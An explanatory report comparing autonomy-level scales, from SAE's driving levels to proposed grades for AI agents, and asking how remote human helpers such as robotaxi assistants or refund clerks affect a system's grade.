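# Levels of autonomy for AI agents that rely on human help

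## What levels of autonomy describe

A level of autonomy is a grade on a scale that describes how a machine and the people around it divide a task. The scale runs from a person doing everything to the machine doing everything with nobody standing by to help. Engineers have drawn up such scales for undersea vehicles, robots and cars, and more recently for software agents. Machines that do the ordinary work alone and turn to a person for the rest are hard to place on these scales.

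A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel comes upon roadworks missing from its map, and its software cannot work out which lane the cones close. The car stops and sends a question to a distant office, where a person looks through its cameras and marks a way round for it to follow. Waymo (2024), Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes nearly this case. On its account the car is still driving itself, because staff may name a lane or even propose a path, but the software evaluates the proposal and stays in control of the driving. A sceptic would reply that a human made the one hard decision of the trip. The two sides disagree only about which part of the job counts as driving.

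Autoblog (2021) reported on a Waymo van that requested a remote specialist's attention in a long work zone, then backed up, blocked the lane and stayed there after the cones were gone. It drove on but stopped again a few blocks later, and a roadside helper got into the driver's seat and finished the ride. Waymo said in its statement that the van was "driving fully autonomously" when it detected the unusual situation.

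The same puzzle arises with software agents. Suppose an online shop lets an agent settle refund claims. The agent reads each claim, checks the order against the shop's rules and pays the money back. Most claims are ordinary, and no employee looks at them. Occasionally the agent passes an odd claim to a clerk, who decides it, such as when the courier's record shows a delivery but the customer swears that nothing came. The shop may well advertise automatic refunds, and a customer with an odd claim may well feel that a person handled it.

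### What the grades are for

The simplest use of autonomy levels is to describe systems. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the driving levels, is meant to let people describe driving features in a "functionally consistent and coherent manner", whatever carmakers call them. Regulators can then attach duties to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, cites the driving levels as proof that a scale can be a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

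Buyers also need the grades, but software buyers mostly lack them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, criticises banks, vendors and supervisors for each using their own vocabulary for agents. Its first author once served as acting head of a US bank regulator. The draft's aim is for two banks with the same set-up to describe it in the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers how an agent behaves.

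Companies also make claims about autonomy to the public, and most of the disputes are about these claims. Some of Waymo's remote staff work 8,500 miles away in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), and members of Congress have begun to ask how the arrangement works. The newsletter Changing Lanes considered the concern overblown, since taxi drivers also radio their dispatcher when a situation is unclear. The comparison is fair, but "autonomous" is, or at least sounds like, a claim that the car drives without human help, and taxi companies make no such claim about their drivers.

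### From undersea vehicles to cars

The first well-known scale came out of a problem much like the robotaxi's. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles that have mechanical arms and sensors, and how the operator's work changes as a computer takes over more of it. It set out ten levels. In the wording that later authors usually quote, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, tells them only if asked at level 8, tells them only if it decides to at level 9, and never tells them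 at level 10.

This scale describes who makes the final decision, and it works best when applied to one decision at a time. The refund agent is around level 7 or 8 when it pays an ordinary claim, but near the bottom when it hands an unusual claim to the clerk with no recommendation. A single level for the whole agent would have to be either an average or the level for the usual case, and a customer with an unusual claim would learn little from either.

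Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. This division helps locate where the car at the roadworks needs help. Its sensors gather the information without trouble, but the analysis fails because the software cannot interpret the cones. If the remote helper only confirms which lane is shut, she helps with the analysis and the car still chooses its path. If she proposes the path, she also contributes to the choice. In both cases the car does the steering. Parasuraman et al. also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. The remote helper's job is an example, since it would not exist if the car had a driver.

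SAE International issued its driving levels in January 2014 and last revised them in April 2021. They grade how much of the dynamic driving task a system performs, that is, the real-time steering, speed control, watching, reacting and manoeuvre planning, without the choice of destination. There are six:

- **Level 0, No Driving Automation:** the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
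- **Level 1, Driver Assistance:** the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2, Partial Driving Automation:** the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.
- **Level 3, Conditional Driving Automation:** the system does all the driving in set conditions, and a person takes over on request.
- **Level 4, High Driving Automation:** the system does all the driving in set conditions and can reach a safe stop without a person.
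- **Level 5, Full Driving Automation:** the system does all the driving wherever a human driver could cope.

Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels in one afternoon. The level also depends on the role each party is expected to play under the design. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, even though they are neglecting it.

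Other fields have borrowed the ladder. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, places a grammar checker at level 1 because it suggests changes and the writer decides whether to accept them. She places a robot vacuum cleaner at level 2 if it needs a person's input after a pause. Her example for level 3 is a surgical robot that sutures a wound alone and calls the surgeon back when it encounters unexpected bleeding. The refund agent is similar to the surgical robot, though less is at stake.

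### Agents, deployments and helpers

"Agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on language models that direct their own steps and use of tools. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so a system that regularly needs help may not clearly qualify. Feng and his co-authors use a looser definition that suits this report better. They define an agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and acts in some environment. Both the refund agent and the software that drives a robotaxi fit this definition.

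A level of autonomy usually describes a deployment, which is one agent as set up with its model, tools, permissions and the people around it. Hsu and colleagues insist on this unit because the same product can be harmless in a test environment where it can only read data, but risky once it holds live credentials. A refund agent that may pay out only small sums and the same agent without a limit are two deployments. Two otherwise identical agents are also different deployments if one has a clerk on call and the other has an inbox that nobody monitors.

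The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a robotaxi, these include the area, road types and weather. For an agent in a bank, Hsu and his co-authors list the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Unannounced roadworks are a problem partly because they can appear within a domain that the car otherwise handles every day.

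Fallback is the response needed when a system fails or leaves its operating domain. A person may take over, or the machine may bring itself into a safe state, where it can stop and wait without causing further harm. For a road vehicle, this is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for business software, describes a counterpart in which the system returns to its last stable state. The refund agent could leave the unusual claim unpaid and mark it as open. The customer would have to wait, but no money would move. A stopped car, however, may block a lane, as Waymo's van did.

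A remote helper is any person away from the machine who answers its requests or acts for it. Examples include a person who tells a robotaxi which lane is closed and a clerk who approves or denies a refund. The term does not specify how much authority the helper has.

### Why a level measures neither skill nor safety

An agent's level of autonomy depends on what it is allowed to do as well as how capable it is. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil give every agent one grade for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. The first grade limits how high the second can go but doesn't otherwise determine it. They compare the agent to an employee who could finish a job unaided but still has to ask for approval. In their worked example, a data engineering agent with a high capability grade runs at a lower permitted level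 because of the risk, the difficulty of undoing mistakes and the state of the organisation around it. The shop could likewise let its agent only propose refunds, which would lower the agent's level without making it less skilled.

Feng and colleagues illustrate how the same agent can work at different levels of autonomy. They keep its model, tools, environment and request fixed, and describe how it would work at each of five levels, from a helper that waits for the user to call on it to a worker that the user only observes. A simple agent can also have a high level of autonomy. Their example is a program that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision.

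Similarly, an agent's level does not determine how safe it is. Hsu and his co-authors grade agents from T0 to T4. At T3, a person takes over when the agent requests help, while at T4 the system must bring itself into a safe state. They argue that a well-built T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable, which is plausible, since a tired clerk who approves everything provides no protection. Safety also depends on what the agent can affect. On that measure alone, they rank a fully autonomous agent with read-only access below an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on whether a human approved it.

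The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall while also claiming more than 170 million autonomous miles and far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The robotaxis' level of autonomy depends on who is supposed to do the driving and the fallback, so neither the defect nor the crash record changes it. Levels are still one input to a judgement of safety, because each step up removes a chance for a person to catch an error. The ARC framework therefore calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

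### Where the helper fits

An assessor who grades a machine on the driving scale, or on the one that Hsu and his co-authors propose, has to determine who performs the task and who must act when the machine cannot continue. For a car with an attentive driver, or an agent that serves one user at a desk, there are few candidates and the answers are usually clear.

The robotaxi's helper is harder to classify. SAE International bases its levels on the roles of three primary actors: the human user, the driving automation system, and the rest of the vehicle. The helper works in a remote office, not in the car, and Waymo maintains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that she is not driving it either, because she watches no vehicle continuously and only gives advice on request, which the software may use or reject. The refund clerk is similarly hard to classify. Feng and his co-authors grade an agent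 by the role of its user, whom they define as whoever makes the initial request. On a strict reading, that is the customer and not the clerk, although unusual claims go to her. Many scales do not specify how help from someone who is neither user nor driver should affect the grade.

The omission matters most when many machines need help at once. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discusses a power cut that put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human helper to confirm first. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a surge of requests created a backlog that delayed some replies. Pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. The cars' level of autonomy was the same as the day before, when the helpers could keep up.

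## Who performs the task

To decide who is driving, an assessor first needs a list of what driving consists of. SAE International divides the dynamic driving task into six subtasks:

1. steering
2. speeding up and slowing down
3. watching the road, which includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response to them
4. carrying out that response
5. planning manoeuvres
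6. making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures

The list leaves out strategic choices, so a passenger who enters a destination is not driving, and neither is a dispatcher who sends an empty car across town.

The remote helper's job at the roadworks falls on both sides of this boundary. If she tells the car to avoid the street and take another road, she has chosen a waypoint and done no driving. But marking a path between the cones is very like planning a manoeuvre, and even telling the car which lane the cones close comes near to classifying an object for it. A sceptic can therefore cite the standard's own list to argue that a human did part of the driving.

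Waymo's defenders can cite the same text, in which SAE International counts a function as driving automation only if the system performs it on a sustained basis. Emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, a moment of human help might matter little when the machine does the rest of the driving. But the comparison is limited, because a driver can finish most trips without the emergency brake activating, while the car at the roadworks may be stuck until somebody answers.

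SAE International lists "summoning or providing remote assistance" under fleet operations, along with dispatching, choosing routes and repairing vehicles. It therefore formally groups the remote helper with mechanics rather than drivers. The helper's distance from the car isn't the reason, because the definitions also cover remote drivers.

### From subtasks to a level

The standard, which has the document number J3016, contains a flow diagram for assigning a level to a feature. The definitions behind it come down to five questions:

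1. Does the feature perform any part of the driving task on a sustained basis? If not, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it control both steering and speed? A feature that controls only one of them is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If the driver still has a share, it is at Level 2.
4. Can it always reach a safe stop without a person when something fails or when it leaves its operating domain? If not, it is at Level 3.
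5. Does it work wherever a human driver could cope? A restricted domain means Level 4, and an unrestricted one means Level 5.

The biggest change in roles is between Levels 2 and 3, when the system takes over watching the road from the driver. Level 1 cruise control tracks its distance from the car in front, but the driver has to notice everything else. None of the questions concerns how often a system gets help or how hard its decisions are, so a robotaxi that performs all six subtasks and can reach a safe stop alone is Level 4 even if it requests advice every day.

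The level belongs to the feature in use, so "a Level 4 car" is at best shorthand. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 1 feature steers the car into a parallel parking space while the driver works the pedals. A Level 2 feature does both while the driver supervises. A car could also crawl along a motorway under a Level 3 traffic-jam feature, return control to its driver when the traffic clears, and end the trip by finding its own parking space at Level 4 with no one inside. By the same rule, the Waymo van that stopped for the cones became an ordinary car driven by a person when the roadside helper took over in the driver's seat.

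A driving feature's level depends on the role its designers expect the user to play, so neither extra care nor neglect changes it. If a user watches the road throughout a Level 3 journey, the feature is still Level 3. If the user's behavior determined the level, it would change whenever the user glanced at a phone, and a buyer could never know it in advance.

This lets carmakers choose, in effect, the level of their own features. Suppose a company writes software that can do all the driving on a motorway. The feature is at Level 2 if it is designed for a driver who must keep watching, but much the same software could be at Level 3 without that requirement. A company could keep the requirement to avoid the duties that regulators attach to Level 3, whether or not its customers actually watch the road.

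A maker can choose a lower level for its system much more easily than a higher one. SAE International requires a Level 4 system to be able to handle the fallback itself. A system that can do so only in some circumstances, for instance when there is an empty hard shoulder beside it, stays at Level 3. A driver can also correctly learn from a low level that watching is her job.

That deals with companies that claim too much, but it does less about those that claim too little, because a maker can assign drivers a role that it knows many of them won't play. SAE International doesn't police these claims either. Use of its standard is "entirely voluntary", and anyone who applies it is responsible for judging whether it suits the purpose. A regulator who ties duties to the levels therefore relies on the company's account of its design, unless the regulator also examines the car.

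SAE International's wording may change soon. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736 and has listed it for revision since June 2023. In March 2026, SAE still listed its April 2021 edition, and neither body lists a successor. The 2021 text also deprecates the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving", though companies still use both.

### Grading an agent by its user's role

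Software agents have no equivalent of the six subtasks, because jobs like writing a report and paying a refund share no basic operations comparable to steering and braking. People who design scales for agents have therefore tended to look at what the human does. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user.

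At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. For example, the agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises reports if she clicks a button, and completes her code when she starts to plot the data. It only makes suggestions unless she calls on it or approves one. Feng and colleagues think "copilot" is a fair name for the agent's role, and they recommend this arrangement for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill.

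At L2, the user is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. The two then work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent reports a paywall, she decides it can skip the article. She can take over its part of the work at any time if it starts repeating the same steps or inventing references.

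At L3 the agent takes the lead and the user acts as a consultant. For example, in a research task, the agent proposes to survey the literature, read a few works closely, frame research questions and then find data to answer them. The user wants to see the questions before the agent looks for data, so it removes the last step from its plan. It later asks her which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable. She can comment, pause the agent or request changes to earlier work, but may be unable to edit its output or take control.

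At L4, the agent contacts its user, the approver, only when it can't solve a problem itself or needs her approval for an action with serious consequences. She can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. When preparing a report, for example, the agent shows her its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. It asks her for a login or the key to an analysis tool, and if she has no key, it changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed document and waits for a yes or no, whereas an L3 agent might have asked her what she wanted.

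The L5 user is an observer. She can read a log while the agent works, and she gets a finished report with figures and code. Her only control is an emergency off-switch. If the agent runs into trouble, it keeps trying or finds a way around the problem. Feng and colleagues are doubtful about building such agents because small errors can compound over many steps. They see a better case for them when the agent works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that human involvement would make the result worse.

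Only L5 rules out all human help. An L4 agent may call on its user whenever it gets stuck, so L4 is not equivalent to SAE Level 4, which requires a driving system to handle its own failures. An agent that stops partway through a job and leaves its user to fix the problem could still be at L4, but it would be closer to Level 3 on the driving scale.

Like J3016, the scale grades how an agent is meant to work. A user who clicks "yes" to every request is still an approver, even though someone reading the log of her approvals might conclude that nobody was checking anything. The role the designer intended for the user is often less clear in software than in a car, where the steering wheel gives the driver some idea of her job. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role when working with agents. Some misunderstood when they needed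 to take over, and others hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it.

### Checking the level from outside

If developers choose the level, other people need a way to check it. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts and tools, in a given environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit organisation, would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the case.

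The certificate would lapse if the set-up changed. For example, an agent given a new tool that can alter a database should seek approval in new situations. Developers could also use certificates when they combine agents from different companies. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might barely communicate and would be difficult to steer or audit.

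This would give the developer less choice than J3016 does. A developer could still design an agent for any level, but it would have to show someone else that the agent behaved accordingly. The certificate sets only a maximum level, so a developer could presumably still give its user more to do than the agent requires.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. A standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, helps the agent on request. The tester first sets a pass mark, *T*, and runs the agent alone. If the agent reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at L5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at L4. If that also fails, the user adds guidance like a consultant's, as at L3, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. The tester then determines the level from logs of what the user did.

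This can be slow, since it takes five rounds to establish that an agent is at L1. A tester can save time by starting from a guess and moving up or down. The method would also identify agents that succeed with a little help, which tests of unaided work miss. Feng and colleagues describe an L4 agent that fails to earn money on its own but succeeds after one simple approval from a user. A pass-or-fail test would make it look safer than an L5 agent that earns the money alone, although the two pose similar risks.

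However, the result depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose that four in every hundred refund claims are odd, and that the agent settles all the others correctly but leaves the odd ones open if no clerk answers. At a pass mark of 95 per cent, the agent passes without the clerk and is rated L5, but at 98 per cent it needs the clerk to pass and is rated L4 or lower.

A tester could reduce the problem by making odd claims a separate task, because the agent has to reach the pass mark on every main task. The test would still measure how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends on its skill. Feng and colleagues want to keep skill and autonomy separate, so their test conflicts with their definition on this point. A better model in the same set-up could earn a higher level even if the designer kept the user's role the same.

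### Principals, experts and tasks

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, stay closer to the driving levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE scale for agents in general. Their reference point is the "principal", the source of an agent's direction or control. It is usually one person or a set of people, though it may be another AI system. The scale has six levels:

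- **A.0:** the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** it can do a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
- **A.2:** it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3:** it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal's input for critical determinations.
- **A.4:** it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
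- **A.5:** it does all tasks without oversight or control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels in SAE J3016, but they mostly count how many tasks an agent can do, whereas J3016 divides a single task into parts. The top half of their scale also drops SAE Level 4's requirement that the system reach a safe stop without help. At A.4, the principal can handle the cases that the agent can't, so an agent with no safe state of its own could be at A.4 but would fall short of SAE Level 4.

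Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are tightly limited and its behaviour is robustly aligned with what people want. They also give separate grades for how much an agent can affect its environment, how complex its goals are and how general it is, so the refund agent's power to move money would not count towards its autonomy grade.

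*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale of autonomy alongside a scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence. The autonomy levels are named for the AI's role. At level 0, there is no AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool that handles routine parts of a task a human controls. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role when a human calls on it. At level 3, it is a collaborator on an equal footing with the human. At level 4, it is an expert that drives the interaction while the human gives guidance or performs subtasks. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

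In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that assists a human in charge, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a human who assists an agent in charge. Morris and colleagues think greater capability unlocks higher levels of autonomy, although people may still prefer a lower level for a particular job. Feng and colleagues put more weight on the designer's choice and argue that a powerful model can make a good agent at any level of autonomy.

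A more recent scale rates individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The research institute lists more than sixty tasks involved in building AI systems, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 0 the AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it "assists", while a human mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a broad request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves what it produces. At 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement.

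In September 2026, Anthropic used this scale to measure how much of its research its Claude models were doing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the results for August. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent is at level 3 or above. None of the work has reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that level 5 would require Claude to spot a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a human.

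The 26 per cent covers work that Claude "leads" but that a person is still responsible for checking. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, likens the scale to the grades for self-driving cars. The top levels are similar, but level 4 is a poor match, because a car feature that needs a human supervisor is at Level 2 at most. The supervisor Epoch AI describes has an easier job than a driver, since she may be able to look at the work when it is finished and doesn't have to catch a mistake within a second or two. In Feng and colleagues' terms, she acts partly as a consultant, when she corrects the AI's course, and partly as an approver.

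A person can supervise a task without seeing each step. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action first. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to humans. So a person supervising a level 4 task may direct and approve the work while software does nearly all the checking of individual actions.

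The ratings call for some caution. Epoch AI describes its own as "quite subjective". According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic used its own model to rate how much of its work Claude does.

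METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since independently examined Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That fits with the empty top level of the index but doesn't confirm the 26 per cent figure. McCandlish also acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

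### Where the refund agent lands

The refund agent's grade as a whole deployment depends on the scale and, in most cases, on how an assessor reads the scale.

| Scale | Grade | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International, by analogy | 3 or 4 | Whether the agent can leave an odd claim safely open by itself |
| Feng and colleagues, with the customer as user | L5 | The customer files the claim and then waits |
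| Feng and colleagues, with the clerk as user | L4 | The clerk steps in only when the agent cannot continue |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 or A.4 | Whether an odd claim is a critical determination or lies outside the agent's normal circumstances |
| *Levels of AGI* | 4 | The AI drives the work and a human performs a subtask |
| Epoch AI | 5 for ordinary claims, 2 for odd ones | Whether the assessor grades them as separate tasks |

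Many of the ratings in the table are 4s, but a 4 means different things on different scales. On the driving scale, it would mean that the agent can recover from problems on its own. In *Levels of AGI*, it means that a human still does part of the work. Epoch AI's level 4 hardly fits the agent, because nobody supervises or approves ordinary refunds. If an assessor had to grade the whole job as one task, the closest description would probably be "little or no human involvement", which is level 5.

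Epoch AI's researchers avoid giving a single grade by splitting a task whenever they think AI would automate its parts at very different times. Ordinary and odd claims meet that test, so the shop would report a grade for each kind and the share of claims at each grade. If four claims in a hundred are odd, 96 per cent of claims would be at level 5 and 4 per cent at level 2. The odd claims would be at level 2 because the agent has read the file and checked the order before the clerk decides. Two grades are more informative than one because a customer with an odd claim could see that a person will decide it.

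Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale lets the assessor choose how to define the agent's job, and the shop could exploit that choice. If the job includes deciding odd claims, the agent relies on a human for critical determinations and is at A.3. If the shop defines the job as settling ordinary claims, the odd ones fall outside the set circumstances and the agent rises to A.4. The clerk handles the same claims under either definition. Carmakers have similar freedom when they define an operating domain.

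The widest gap in the table is between the customer and the clerk. Feng and colleagues treat the customer, who made the request, as the user, so the agent is at L5 even while the clerk is deciding the claim. As long as nobody involved the customer, the agent would stay at L5 if the shop hired ten more clerks and sent them half of all claims, or if it dismissed its only clerk and let the unusual claims pile up.

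An assessor might therefore treat the clerk as the user. She didn't request anything, so the definition doesn't really cover her, but the standby user in Feng and colleagues' own evaluation does much the same job. On this reading, the agent is at L4, because it turns to her only when it is stuck. L4 is still an awkward fit, because the agent gives her no recommendation to approve and she takes over the decision, which is more like what a collaborator can do at L2.

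Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "principal" is broader, since it can be a set of people. The shop could be the principal, with the clerk as one of its members. But the managers who set the refund rules may never look at a claim, while the clerk may spend all day answering the agent without any power to change the rules. A level defined by what "the principal" does would have to combine the managers' role with the clerk's. *Levels of AGI* and Epoch AI's scale refer simply to a human. That covers the clerk, but it also covers a customer who sends a photograph of a damaged parcel when the agent requests one.

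The same problem arises with robotaxis. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, a robotaxi involves its user when it needs its passenger to shut a door, but not when a remote helper gives it a path through roadworks.

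## Who must act when a driving system cannot continue

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who must perform the fallback when the automated driving system can't continue. SAE International treats the fallback as a separate function from the driving task. A system may drive well in its domain and still be unable to handle a failed sensor.

A system failure or an exit from the operating domain triggers the fallback. A system failure is a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. A person who performs the fallback can park the car or keep driving. Under the definition, an automated system can only bring the car to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash, so the trip ends at least for the time being.

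### When a fallback is due

It can be hard to tell when a car has left its domain. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clear lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature relies on its map or follows the car ahead. If they stay faded for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat. The system determines when changed conditions call for a fallback, so its designers in effect decide how much fading requires one.

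The robotaxi at the roadworks is a harder case. SAE International describes almost the same situation: a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its operating domain, reports that it can't proceed, and receives a new path from a remote person. Nothing has broken and the car hasn't left its domain, so neither trigger has clearly occurred. The standard treats this as remote assistance and doesn't mention a fallback.

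The text doesn't settle whether a car that can't read cones inside its own domain has failed. One could argue that it has, because it isn't doing what its makers designed it to do. The text defines a system failure as a malfunction and excludes momentary lapses caused by design limits, but it makes that exclusion only for Level 1 and 2 features. Elsewhere it describes the fallback more broadly, as what happens when an automated system can't continue to perform the complete driving task, and the stop at the cones probably fits that description.

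The level is the same on either reading, as long as the car can stop by itself. But the choice of reading would matter to anyone who used fallbacks to measure reliability. On the narrow reading, a company could truthfully report no fallbacks for a car that stopped every day to ask for directions.

### A request at Level 3, a stop at Level 4

Suppose a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway jams comes upon a crash scene it can't get through. It issues a request to intervene, an alert for the person in the driver's seat to take over promptly. The feature keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps more slowly, while she puts down her book and looks at the road. She takes the wheel and steers round the wreck. The car can still be driven, so she doesn't need to bring it to a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition. If it had been too damaged to drive on, stopping it safely would have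 been her job.

SAE International uses the term "fallback-ready user" for the person who must act when the driving system cannot continue. The user doesn't have to watch the road but must be receptive, just as someone can notice a ringing telephone without listening for it. This includes noticing some failures that set off no alert. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, the user should feel it and act. The user needn't notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror, since the system can drive without it.

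A Level 3 system must issue its takeover request early enough for the person to respond appropriately, but the standard is no more precise about the timing than "several seconds." The system must also release the controls immediately whenever the person asks for them, because the person may have noticed a fault that the system doesn't monitor, such as a broken suspension part.

At Level 4 nobody has to be receptive. When a robotaxi in a city centre has a system failure, it turns on its hazard lights, drives to the side of the road, parks and calls for assistance. It may do this at reduced speed or with limited steering, which engineers call limp-home mode. If one of its computers has failed, a backup computer may drive until the car has stopped.

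A Level 4 car can still alert the person in the driver's seat. For example, a feature that works only on motorways may warn her that the motorway is about to end and that she will have to drive the rest of the way. The warning might look exactly like a Level 3 request to intervene, but she is a passenger until she chooses to drive. If she sleeps through it, the car will park itself. If she asks for the controls in the middle of a tight bend, the system may delay handing them over. A car with no steering wheel never has to hand over control.

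### Why "usually" means Level 3

Many systems could fall between these descriptions, such as a feature that can park the car only when there is an empty hard shoulder beside it. SAE International classifies this feature as Level 3, and its standard forbids fractional levels, such as "partial" Level 4 or 3.7.

The levels are meant to describe roles, so a feature that can bring itself to a safe stop in 99 emergencies out of 100 is at the same level as one that manages only half of them. This can seem harsh because the maker of the better feature gets no credit for the improvement, but the driver's role is the same with either one. She doesn't know in advance which emergencies the feature will fail to handle, so she has to stay awake and receptive for all of them.

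A feature that occasionally relies on a person to perform the fallback is at Level 3, even if that person is remote. SAE International adds that this classification does not imply that the feature is unsafe.

A Level 4 car that once fails to reach a safe stop doesn't drop to Level 3, because its level depends on its design. Similarly, a Level 5 feature in one of the standard's examples remains at Level 5 after meeting a road it can't handle. A bystander might see the same stranded car whether it has a Level 3 feature, whose maker planned for a person to step in, or a defective Level 4 feature that was meant to stop safely without one.

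### Stops that are not the system's doing

A car can also stop when neither the user nor the automated system performs the fallback. Suppose a Level 3 traffic jam feature prompts its user to take over because the traffic has cleared, but she has fallen asleep. The car may then brake to a controlled stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and defines it as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system. The vehicle does this either when a Level 3 user has not responded for a prolonged time or after an event so catastrophic that the automated system can no longer control the car.

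| What happens | What stops the car | Term in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A Level 3 user responds to a breakdown and parks | The user | Minimal risk condition |
| A Level 3 user never responds and the car halts in its lane | A vehicle function | Failure mitigation strategy |
| A Level 4 system has a fault but still works well enough to stop the car | The automated driving system | Minimal risk condition |
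| A Level 4 system loses its main and backup power | A vehicle function | Failure mitigation strategy |

Failure mitigation does not affect a car's level. A Level 3 car that brakes in its lane when the user is asleep does not become Level 4, and a Level 4 car that has an emergency brake in case all its computers fail is still Level 4. If failure mitigation counted, almost any car with a driver monitor and automatic brakes might look like Level 4.

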